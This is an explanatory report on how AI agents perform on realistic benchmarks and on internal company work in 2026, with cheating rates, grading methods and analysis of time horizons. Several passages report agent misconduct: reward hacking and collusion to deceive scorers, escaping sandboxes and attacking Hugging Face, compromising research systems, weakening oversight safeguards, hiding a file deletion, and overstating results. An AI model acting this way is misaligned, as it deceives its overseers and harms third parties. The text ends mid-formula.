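Some agents pass by cheating. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public ranking of agents by the share of runs in which they cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A grader that measured only the free space would have passed it.

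| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so the order of the best models is uncertain. But chance can't explain the difference between 4% and 50%. The fall in cheating from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 suggests that a developer can reduce it considerably from one model to the next.

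An agent may cheat and still fail, so a cheating rate does not show how much cheating adds to a benchmark score. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured this effect by checking every run of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Excluding passes that involved cheating lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. The lower figure probably understates what the models could do, since some of them might have solved the same tasks honestly if no shortcut had been available. Increasingly strict instructions not to cheat reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although for four models such an instruction increased it.

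The same model can also cheat far more often in a group than alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, including agents that rarely did so alone. Fewer cheated when an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, but 34% still did. Instructions also affected cheating. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. The tracker's low rates for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in those 25 scenarios may therefore not hold for large teams of agents.

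Cheating on a test can cause harm outside it, as happened in July 2026. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages during a cybersecurity test, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Agents in the test also escaped from their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

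### What evaluators have changed

Many evaluators now keep their tasks private. Gray Swan does this to keep them out of training data. OpenAI recommends it too, citing its own benchmark GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. But a private benchmark may contain just as many mistakes as a public one, and only its owner can look for them. OpenAI's engineers could find the faults in SWE-Bench Pro, and the Princeton group could drop the faulty τ-bench tasks, because other people had published those benchmarks.

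Human review catches faults that tests miss, but it is slow and inconsistent. At more than 40 hours per task, the 100 tasks in FrontierCode's main set would have taken over 4,000 hours to write. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written code that their own projects had accepted. AI is making some of this work easier. OpenAI found that its AI reviewers and its engineers largely agreed about which kinds of fault a task had, and it expects models to uncover problems that once took too much work to look for.

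Evaluators also audit full runs, as METR does for its time horizons. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to review all of an agent's reasoning and actions during a test and flag any step that broke the rules. NIST, the US standards institute, has people confirm each case of successful cheating that its software finds. Both warn that their tools may miss cases, so the published rates are minimum estimates.

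Other evaluators try to remove the opportunity to copy the solution. For its SWE-bench Verified runs, Epoch AI cuts off the internet and deletes the part of the project's history that contains the human solution. This works well against copying, but it also makes the test less like the job, because programmers normally look things up online. FrontierCode 1.1 allows internet access and, according to Epoch AI, gives zero to runs flagged for consulting a source that contains the solution. That is closer to real work, but the score depends on the audit catching every such run.

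## How often agents finish tasks built to resemble real work

An accurate grader is of little use if the tasks don't resemble the work people want done. Since October 2025, several groups have built benchmarks from everyday requests, paid freelance jobs and professionals' assignments. The best scores on these benchmarks range from about 16% to 62%, depending largely on where the tasks came from and how good the work had to be.

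### Everyday requests in a cluttered workspace

ShellBench, the set of everyday tasks mentioned earlier, comes from the OpenClaw Foundation, the non-profit behind the open-source harness OpenClaw, and several partners. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) built it from about 10.5 million requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share. Software grouped similar requests, and a language model examined the 250 largest groups and wrote a typical scenario for each of the 233 it found coherent. Developers then built tasks around these scenarios, with files and applications, and four people reviewed each task. The tasks therefore imitate common requests but are not copies of actual ones.

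A typical request is 43 words long and comes with 188 files. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant where a woman named Zainab can meet three friends that evening. It must write a short note recommending one and list the exact files it used to decide on budget and timing. A saved web page shows one restaurant as open, but a newer email from the restaurant announces a private party. A Thai restaurant has a free table, but at its more distant branch. One guest cannot eat shellfish, another cannot eat sesame, and Zainab has to be back online by 8:45. The right choice is a restaurant that has already confirmed a table for four and noted both allergies.

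Agents attempted this task 531 times and chose the right restaurant 522 times. Only 152 attempts passed, and 331 failed solely because they didn't name all the required files. Koc (2026) concludes in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that finding information and carrying it through to the final answer are different abilities. The request did ask for the files, but the grading was strict. A note that left out one of the five expected records got zero, the same score as a note recommending the closed restaurant.

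Ninety of the 100 tasks have a list of criteria like this one, typically with seven or eight items, and programs grade the other ten tasks. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. If an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each of eight criteria, independently of the others, it will pass about 66% of its attempts (0.95^8).

Koc and colleagues tested 12 models in five harnesses, with three attempts at each of three levels of reasoning effort. They skipped one pairing of model and harness that would have required changes to the harness, which left 53,100 attempts. The table gives averages for six of the models.

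| Model | Passed | Passed all three attempts | Broke a safety requirement | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 9.4% | $1.10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 12.2% | $0.83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 9.7% | $0.19 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 20.6% | $0.46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 16.2% | $0.32 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 20.6% | $0.01 |

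The dinner task is an extreme case of a common fault. Rubio-Licht, who interviewed Koc, reports that 51% of failures involved leaving information out, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected it. The paper does not give these figures, but its rescoring supports the point. When Koc and colleagues ignored the criteria about naming sources, Astra's pass rate rose from 62.5% to 70.5% and Opus 5.5's from 47.0% to 58.0%, which removed about a fifth of each model's failures. Also ignoring the criteria about outdated information removed about a third in total.

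Leaving out a source makes the work much harder to check, because the user has to either trust the recommendation or search the files again.

GPT-6.1 Sol, which came third in the test, also graded the 90 tasks. Human annotators checked 278 of its decisions on single criteria and agreed with 89.9% of them. They upheld 94% of its passes but only 80% of its failures. ShellBench may still not be too harsh overall, because agents meet most criteria, so a 6% error rate among the passes may affect more attempts than a 20% error rate among the failures. Koc and colleagues did not have people grade whole attempts, which would have shown which error matters more. They also give no pass rate for people, so it is unclear how often a careful human assistant would meet every criterion.

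### Three attempts at the same task

Over three attempts at each task, Astra succeeded at least once on 75.1% of the tasks (its pass@3) and every time on 48.8% (its pass^3). Rubio-Licht describes this as an accuracy of 75% that dropped to 49% when the testers repeated the test two more times. But both figures summarise the same three attempts, so the gap between them is not a decline with repetition.

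The two figures imply that Astra passed 48.8% of the tasks every time, failed 24.9% every time, and had mixed results on the other 26.3%. With the same 62.5% chance on every task, it would have passed 94.7% of them at least once and only 24.4% every time. Whether Astra passes therefore depends mostly on the task, as it did for GPT-5 on METR's tasks. But on about a quarter of these tasks, a user can infer little about the next attempt from one success.

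Some of the agents' apparent inconsistency may come from the grader. When the researchers ran the grader repeatedly on 40 unchanged submissions, six received both a pass and a fail.

### Safety requirements

Across all models, 15.7% of attempts broke at least one safety requirement. In a task about freight charges, for example, 40% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment.

But the overall rate probably overstates how often agents did something dangerous. In the tasks the group plans to publish, agents most often failed the safety requirement to make sure somebody would pick up a child from school. An answer fails that requirement if it doesn't mention the pickup, and an answer can fail six of the ten most-failed requirements in those tasks by leaving something out. An attempt that leaves no files also fails every requirement, which helps explain Gemini 4 Carbon's high rate.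 Its rate falls from 20.6% to 15.8% when only attempts that left files are counted. Annotators also upheld only 10 of the 17 safety failures they checked.

Agents satisfied all the criteria for correctness in 26,151 attempts, but in 2,589 of these (9.9%) they broke a safety requirement, for example by revealing something private in an otherwise correct reply. A user who checked only whether the answer was right would have accepted these attempts.

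### Changing the harness

ShellBench also tested, on a large scale, the view that many failures come from the set-up. For the 11 models that ran in all five harnesses, the average pass rate ranged from 42.9% in Claude Code to 45.2% in OpenClaw. The choice of model explained 95.7% of the variation in pass rates, and the choice of harness explained 0.4%. The models' share was so large partly because some of them were very weak. Among the five best models, the choice of harness explained 16.5% of the variation.

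The averages obscure how poorly some models perform in particular harnesses. Astra passed 65.3% of attempts in the harness Pi and 55.4% in Claude Code, while Meta's Muse Wonder Full passed 56.0% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. Part of Muse Wonder Full's gap arose because 18.9% of its attempts in Claude Code produced no files. The harness can also affect what an agent reports. On the dinner task, GPT-6.1 Sol failed solely for missing sources in eight of nine attempts in Codex, OpenAI's programming harness, but in only one of nine in OpenClaw.

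These results suggest that switching to another general-purpose harness would not fix most failures on everyday tasks. But each harness had only its default tools, so the study does not show what an engineer could achieve by adapting one to a particular job. The study also gives little reason to prefer the foundation's own harness, OpenClaw. It came first by 0.01 percentage points, and it dropped to fourth when the researchers ignored the criteria about sources and outdated information.

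The choice of harness affected cost more than pass rate. An attempt with Astra cost an estimated $0.60 in Pi and $1.94 in OpenClaw, where Astra's pass rate was about three percentage points lower.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the research non-profit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and tests, compares agents with professionals. Its 240 projects cover 23 kinds of freelance work and represent more than 6,000 hours of professional labour, an average of over 25 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total.

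In one project, a client asks for a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone instead of its emerald-cut one. Human evaluators count the project as automated only if the agent's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered.

When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The update does not cover GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2, so today's best agents may do better.

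The three newer agents had a stronger set-up as well as better models. The Center ran them in Claude Code or Codex on a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications, for up to 24 hours per project. A second agent reviewed each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the reviewer was satisfied or the project reached its spending limit of $50 ($150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run). The Center says the reviewing agent improved results, but the published scores do not show how much of the sixfold increase came from the set-up.

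Most of the work is still not good enough to sell. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier agents' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. For another client, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, which it had made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model of the room was a rough, untextured shape.

A grader that looked only at the picture would miss this. The Center built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four earlier agents matched the human evaluators'. The judge then passed more than twice as many projects as people had, with 17.9% against 6.25% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% against 8.33% for Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. The Center's explanation for the higher pass rates is that a judge has to open and inspect the files in professional software, and today's agents are bad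 at using such software, whether to do the work or to grade it. ShellBench's grader has an easier job because it mostly checks text and answers one narrow question at a time.

On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success rates on freelance projects stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer. This is a problem for METR's time horizon, which assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for agents. According to the Center, current agents can't transcribe music, which can be quick for a professional, but they can finish in minutes some programming or digital art that would take a person hours.

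The best agent had only about 38 successes, so a weak trend would be hard to detect. But METR's curves are steep. On GPT-5's curve, the odds of success fall by a factor of about 20 between a one-hour task and a 40-hour task, a drop that should be visible even in a small sample. The time horizon may therefore be a good measure for software work but a poor one for remote work in general.

### Professional assignments and live websites

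*Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark from a team led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, covers an even wider range of jobs. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* describes its tasks as actual assignments from working professionals. Yiyou Sun, one of the benchmark's main authors, told an interviewer that the group wanted to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027.

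The first results, from June 2026, did not support those predictions. The UCLA Faculty Association's *No Grade Inflation at Berkeley for AI* (2026), which quotes Berkeley's student newspaper, gives pass rates of 24% for GPT-5.5 and 22% for Fable 5, with models from Google, DeepSeek and xAI below 16%. Only a perfect score counts as a pass. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the test, reports in its summary, *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), that leading models averaged less than 1% on the benchmark's hardest level.

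Scores have risen since. Snorkel AI's current ranking has Claude Opus 5.5 first with 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra second with 34.2%. Snorkel AI says version 1.1 of the test has 122 reference tasks, so changes to the tasks may account for part of the rise. Still, the rise and the Remote Labor Index suggest that, as those who see growing autonomy would expect, agents are improving quickly on realistic work too, though from a much lower starting point.

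ClawBench tests agents on live websites, whose content the tester cannot control. The tasks include booking travel, ordering food and applying for a job. TIGER-AI-Lab's project page, *ClawBench*, lists 153 tasks on 144 websites and a top score of 33.3%. An AI evaluator compares each attempt with a human example.

Some older web tests checked only whether the agent reached the right final step. TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* also checks what the agent submitted, so an agent that orders a meal to the wrong address fails. Its public ranking, which includes a newer set of 130 tasks, lists an agent that submitted something in 48% of the tasks but passed only 18%, so about three-fifths of its submissions contained mistakes. On a real website, the user would lose money or time because of many of these mistakes, since the order would already have gone through.

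### Open research questions

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave two models a research problem with no answer key. They had to invent a method of training AI models that would match a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that they could have invented it.

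In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions from unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Two projects are far too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that agents are now better at getting an experiment to run than at drawing a conclusion from it that an expert will accept.

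AI has also succeeded at very hard research, as with the Unique Games Conjecture, where a program could check the proof. In these two studies, however, people had to judge whether the work was good, as they did with METR's judgment tasks.

### Why the scores differ so much

| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShellBench | 100 chores modelled on common requests | Meeting every criterion on a list | 62.5% |
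| Agents' Last Exam | Professional assignments in 55 fields | A perfect score | 38.2% |
| ClawBench | 153 everyday tasks on live websites | Submitting the right details | 33.3% |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 paid freelance projects | Work at least as good as a professional's | 15.8% |

A single model's results vary across benchmarks as much as the best scores do, and those come from different models. GPT-5.5 passed 79.5% of attempts on Princeton's selection of airline tasks, 24% on Agents' Last Exam and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

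Task length probably explains less of the difference between these benchmarks than one would expect. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index take professionals 25 hours on average, while agents spent a median of one to three minutes on a ShellBench task, depending on the harness. But within the Remote Labor Index, longer projects were no harder for agents. GPT-6 Astra can finish about half of METR's technical tasks that take people a working week, yet it passes only 62.5% of ShellBench's chores, which would presumably take a person far less time. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, whereas agents on ShellBench have to work from a folder of contradictory files.

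The kind of file matters more. Many of the freelance projects require video, sound or 3D models, which an agent has to create and also inspect through professional software. Spreadsheets can be difficult too. On MBABench 2.0, where agents build financial models from 101 expert-written tasks, Snorkel AI lists a best score of 15.8%, for Astra in Codex. Astra scores only 7.9% in ChatGPT, so the set-up matters much more on this test than it did on ShellBench.

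Three of the four benchmarks in the table explicitly give no credit for nearly finished work. On ShellBench, removing the criteria on sources and outdated information raises Astra's pass rate by about a fifth, to 74.7%, and more than doubles that of the much weaker DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 21.1% to 44.6%. Strict grading therefore lowers every score and makes weak agents look further behind.

The Remote Labor Index has the strictest standard, since an agent has to match a professional's finished work. A second professional would presumably also fall short on some projects, just as METR's maintainers rejected some of the human-written code they reviewed. If freelance work is similar, the realistic maximum score is well below 100%, and 15.8% is closer to human performance than it looks.

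Designers also choose how hard the tasks are. ShellBench's developers started from the most common kinds of request, but most tasks include a complication, such as conflicting records or accounts that look alike. An automated review, which included attempts by GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5, then considered whether each task was fair and suitably difficult. Agents' Last Exam has a level that almost no agent can pass, and including more tasks from that level would lower the scores even if the agents stayed the same. None of these percentages estimates the share of real work that agents can do.

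Even the ranking of models depends on the test. Opus 5.5 is four points ahead of Astra on Agents' Last Exam but more than 15 points behind it on ShellBench. A company choosing an agent would learn more from a small trial on its own files than from either benchmark.

Realistic benchmarks may still be easier than the jobs they imitate. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests for Epoch AI. They expect progress on these tests to accompany real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelancer usually has to find out what the client wants, ask for missing material and respond when the client changes their mind. An agent could do well on all 240 Remote Labor Index projects without doing any of this.

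## What records of live use show

Benchmark designers decide in advance what each task is and what counts as finishing it. Records of live use cover work that people needed done and gave to an agent, often with a vague request or on a half-broken system. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how agents perform for their own staff. By one calculation, these agents finish four out of five tasks that would take a person about ten minutes, while benchmark scores suggest they can do the same with tasks that would take more than six hours. Much of the dispute is about how much of that difference is due to the agents themselves rather than to how the two figures are calculated.

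### How OpenAI counts successes

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes coding agents at work in the company's research organisation. Its data cover most of the agents' use there, including use by people who build infrastructure or manage projects as well as those who run experiments.

OpenAI used another AI agent to judge whether the tasks that researchers requested had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, whereas METR paid people to attempt most of its older tasks. OpenAI then dropped every task whose outcome was uncertain. It also left out of its chart of success over time any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

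Dropping uncertain cases can change the measured success rate a great deal. Suppose the classifier cannot tell what happened in 300 of 1,000 tasks, and half of the other 700 succeeded. The published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be from 35% to 65%. It is probably in the lower half of that range, because a researcher who gives up on a session leaves less evidence than one who uses the result.

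A classifier can also record work as a success before somebody finds an error in it. For example, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts from its October mathematical results the day after releasing them because of a sign error, and revised 14 others that day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Those manuscripts had many expert readers, but a script that one researcher uses for one experiment may have none to catch its errors.

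The September figures counted a task as a success even if a researcher had intervened. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one intervention. Agents that need occasional correction can still be useful, but these success rates don't show that they can work alone.

An interruption doesn't always show a weakness in the agent. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Most employers would want an agent to ask at that point. If a classifier counts the engineer's reply as an intervention, a careful agent will look less autonomous than one that recklessly deploys without asking.

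### Success by length and kind of work

In November OpenAI published a sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It used an updated method and reported how often coding agents succeeded without any human intervention, which is close to the end-to-end success rate that benchmarks measure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures.

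| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. That is a large improvement for seven months, and it supports the view that rising benchmark scores reflect real gains. But agents still failed or needed help on more than half of the tasks that take a person a morning.

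The kind of work mattered even more than its length. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. Under METR's formula, with the slope implied by the October figures, a task would have to become about 40 times longer for the success rate to fall from 79% to 25%. A single time horizon for "research work" therefore averages over jobs that differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

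This also makes the rise since March harder to interpret, because OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If half of an agent's tasks are monitoring and half are serving code, it succeeds 52% of the time. If monitoring rises to three quarters of its tasks, its success rate rises to 65.5%, even though the agent hasn't improved. Such a shift is plausible, since OpenAI reported in September that the use of agents for monitoring, among other kinds of work, had grown notably since January.

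But researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks over the same period, which would tend to lower the success rate within each group. The published figures don't show which effect was larger. To find out, OpenAI could give today's agents a random sample of the tasks researchers assigned in March.

### Naam's comparison

In his criticism of METR's chart, Naam compares two estimates of the 80% horizon, one based on what companies report about their own staff's work and the other on benchmarks. For the same models, the benchmark estimate is 33 times as long as the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

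Naam puts the 80% horizon of the best model on September 1 at 26.7 hours, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons must therefore be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If he used the same internal figures for the matched comparison, the benchmark estimates for the companies' own models were about 6.6 hours at OpenAI (33 × 12 minutes) and 6.2 hours at Google (41 × 9 minutes).

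His figure for Google draws on the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a model Google released in October. Google's safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), also describes limited automation. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and says some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved.

The 12 minutes may look strange next to a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, but the two are compatible. A rough check needs only the October figures and METR's formula. Take the middle of each group on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. The logarithm of the odds of success is −0.160 at 46% and −0.619 at 35%. One doubling of task length separates the two groups, so

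β = 0.619 − 0.160 = 0.459.

The 50% horizon and the 80% horizon follow from this slope:

h = 2.83 × 2^(−0.160/0.459) ≈ 2.2 hours

t₈₀ = 2.2 × 2^(−1.386/0.459) ≈ 0.27 hours, or 16 minutes.

This is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. The horizon is so short because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, which means tasks have to be much shorter before success rises to 80%.

The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. The internal 50% horizon therefore grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months would give almost fourfold growth. The internal 80% horizon grew by only about a third. This agrees with Naam's claim that the gap has been widening, at least for high success rates. METR expects horizons at different success rates to grow at similar speeds, but that does not seem to have happened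 in these logs.

But both results depend on two data points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. The next table shows how much small changes shift the October horizons.

| Assumption | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| Success on the longer tasks was 30%, not 35% | 2.4 hours | 36 minutes |
| Success on the longer tasks was 40%, not 35% | 1.8 hours | 2 minutes |
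| 10% of all tasks were impossible | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% of all tasks were impossible | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |

An error of five percentage points in one number can move the 80% horizon from 2 minutes to 36. Doing better on long tasks shortens the agent's 80% horizon, because it makes the curve flatter. Success rates for tasks of 5 to 30 minutes would be much better evidence than any curve. The 50% horizon hardly moves, and it still differs widely between METR's tasks and OpenAI's logs. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon on METR's tasks is 40 hours, it is about 18 times the 2.2 hours implied by the logs.

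### Whether the gap is as large as it looks

Naam's benchmark figures are estimates. He takes a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, and converts it into a time horizon on METR's scale. Critics have objected that the ECI may be the wrong measure for this, and the conversion adds uncertainty.

It does not seem to have inflated the matched figures, though. In METR's first paper, the 80% horizon was a fourth to a sixth of the 50% horizon. If that still holds, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of about 7 to 10 hours, slightly longer than the 6 to 7 hours implied by Naam's ratios. The 26.7-hour estimate for the best model is less trustworthy. METR called measurements above 16 hours on its older tasks unreliable, and the comparison is between the best model from any company and what OpenAI's and Google's staff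 achieved with the agents they had. The ratios of 133 and 177 are therefore a poor measure of the gap. Naam also finds that the scenario *AI 2027*, an influential forecast of very rapid AI progress, overshoots the internal horizons by factors of 111 and 114, which counts against the forecast but is not evidence about benchmarks.

Another objection is that some of the tasks in a company's logs are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault on a machine it cannot reach, or to get a good result from an idea that does not work. If a share m of the tasks is impossible and the agent succeeds on the others with probability p, the logs will show a success rate of

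(1 − m) × p.

If 20% of tasks were impossible, a perfect agent would only just reach 80%, and any real agent would have no 80% horizon. METR's timed tasks do not have this problem, because somebody completed each of them. As the table shows, correcting for a 20% share would raise OpenAI's 80% horizon from 16 to 44 minutes. This large correction would still leave Naam's ratio at about 12, down from 33. Besides, employees are supposed to notice impossible requests and say so, and an agent that spends hours on one has failed in a way that matters to its user.

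A more serious difficulty is that the two scales may measure the working time of different kinds of people. METR times people who are new to the task, and on changes to METR's own software they took 5 to 18 times as long as its staff. If OpenAI's estimates refer to a researcher who already knows the code, 12 minutes of their time would correspond to between 1 and 3.6 hours on METR's scale, and Naam's ratio of 33 would fall to between about 2 and 7.

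That range comes from a handful of tasks at one organisation, and the estimates may not assume a person with inside knowledge. Still, it plausibly explains much of the gap without anyone's data being wrong. If so, METR's scale would compare agents with a capable outsider, while the internal figures would compare them with the staff whose work they are supposed to take over. Naam is right that the second comparison is the useful one for a company deciding what to delegate, but his claim that the charts are wrong is less well supported.

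Naam's critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic has not published success rates by task length, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation for its models. It instead measures the share of work that Claude "led", meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. According to The Rundown AI, that share of Anthropic's AI research and development work rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on ratings by Claude. It does not measure how many attempts failed, so an agent could lead a quarter of the work while needing frequent correction.

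### Whether research has sped up

If agents finished as much real work as their benchmark scores suggest, the companies that use them most should be making faster progress. METR's independent assessment of Anthropic, published in November, gives some support for this. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's models had been improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, takes this as a sign that AI could be improving itself with little human help in less than a year. He stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the assessment found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

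METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The acceleration is also in benchmark scores on well-defined tasks, so it cannot show that performance on untidy work has kept up with them.

Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a series of short LessWrong posts, that OpenAI's November data count against METR's conclusion. Researchers' use of coding tools had grown by about 900% since July, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled out. Grendel1209 reasons that if agents were doubling the pace of research at Anthropic, OpenAI should see a similar effect, because its models are not far behind.

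The flat line may have other causes. Experiments need computing power, which OpenAI lists as a limit on progress separate from labour. On July 20, the company also shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems. It brought the service back with much tighter restrictions. Teams had to rework their methods, and training by reinforcement learning fell sharply, so the agents' breach may explain some of the apparent stagnation.

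OpenAI's researchers clearly find agents worth using despite the failures. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices. The Rundown AI reports that more than two thirds of researchers had, on average, at least four agents running at once at the day's peak. If each of four agents independently has a 46% chance of finishing its task, fewer than two will finish on average, and all four will finish about 4% of the time. The agents can still be worth the money for an expert who quickly notices which ones went wrong.

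Some of the evidence comes from workplace habits, a survey and interviews rather than from a classifier. OpenAI's researchers post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team stopped holding regular troubleshooting sessions because attendance fell. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. That choice was hypothetical, and employees of a company that sells agents may value them more than other people do. In interviews, researchers also complained of "AI slop" and of the agents' poor research judgment. The agents appear to be very useful to people who can check their work, but this evidence doesn't show that they could do it unsupervised.

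### Running a shop

Unlike the tasks that OpenAI researchers can break their work into, running a business has no set end, and early decisions affect what is possible later. In a 2025 trial called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in simulated and real businesses, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the products, set prices, ordered stock and dealt with customers by message, while people did the physical work.

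The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent. Most of the individual steps were easy, and the agent could find suppliers for unusual requests. But it turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and repeatedly let them talk it into discounts. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. A test of single tasks would have counted finding the cubes as a success and ended before the agent sold them at a loss.

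Anthropic blamed part of this on the set-up, and a second phase later that year partly supported that explanation. The agent got newer models, better tools for tracking customers and costs, and instructions to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss became rare. A second agent, meant to act as manager, helped much less. Customers could still talk the agents into mistakes. In one case both agents were keen on a contract to buy onions at a later date for a price fixed in advance, until somebody pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids trading in onion futures.

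The models and the set-up changed together, so the trial cannshow how much each contributed. It also gives no success rate, because one shop is a single long attempt. Many of the shop's customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed testing the agent's limits. Ordinary customers would probably haggle less, but a shop open to the public would also attract people with worse intentions.

Andon Labs' simulated version, Vending-Bench 2, allows repeated attempts under the same conditions. Agents run a vending machine for a simulated year, and their score is the money they have at the end. *Gemini 3 model card leaked* (2025), a transcription of Google's results from that November, lists final balances of about $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, about $3,800 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and under $600 for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. All had started with $500. A simulation like this can rank models by how well they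 manage a long series of decisions, but it is less useful for predicting how they will handle real customers who ask for free snacks.

### Incidents without a number of runs

Published incidents are another record of live use, and there were many in 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face in July, Fortune (2026) reports that a different group of OpenAI's agents took over a page on a German wiki and that OpenAI had failed to disclose it. EconoTimes reports that two of the company's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which, according to the state's attorney general, agents escaped their testing environments.

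Eighty escapes are alarming, but without the number of runs nobody can turn them into a failure rate. If they happened in 10,000 runs, the agents escaped in 0.8% of them, or one in 125. If they happened in ten million, the rate was one in 125,000. The number of incidents that the public hears about is roughly

I = N × r × d,

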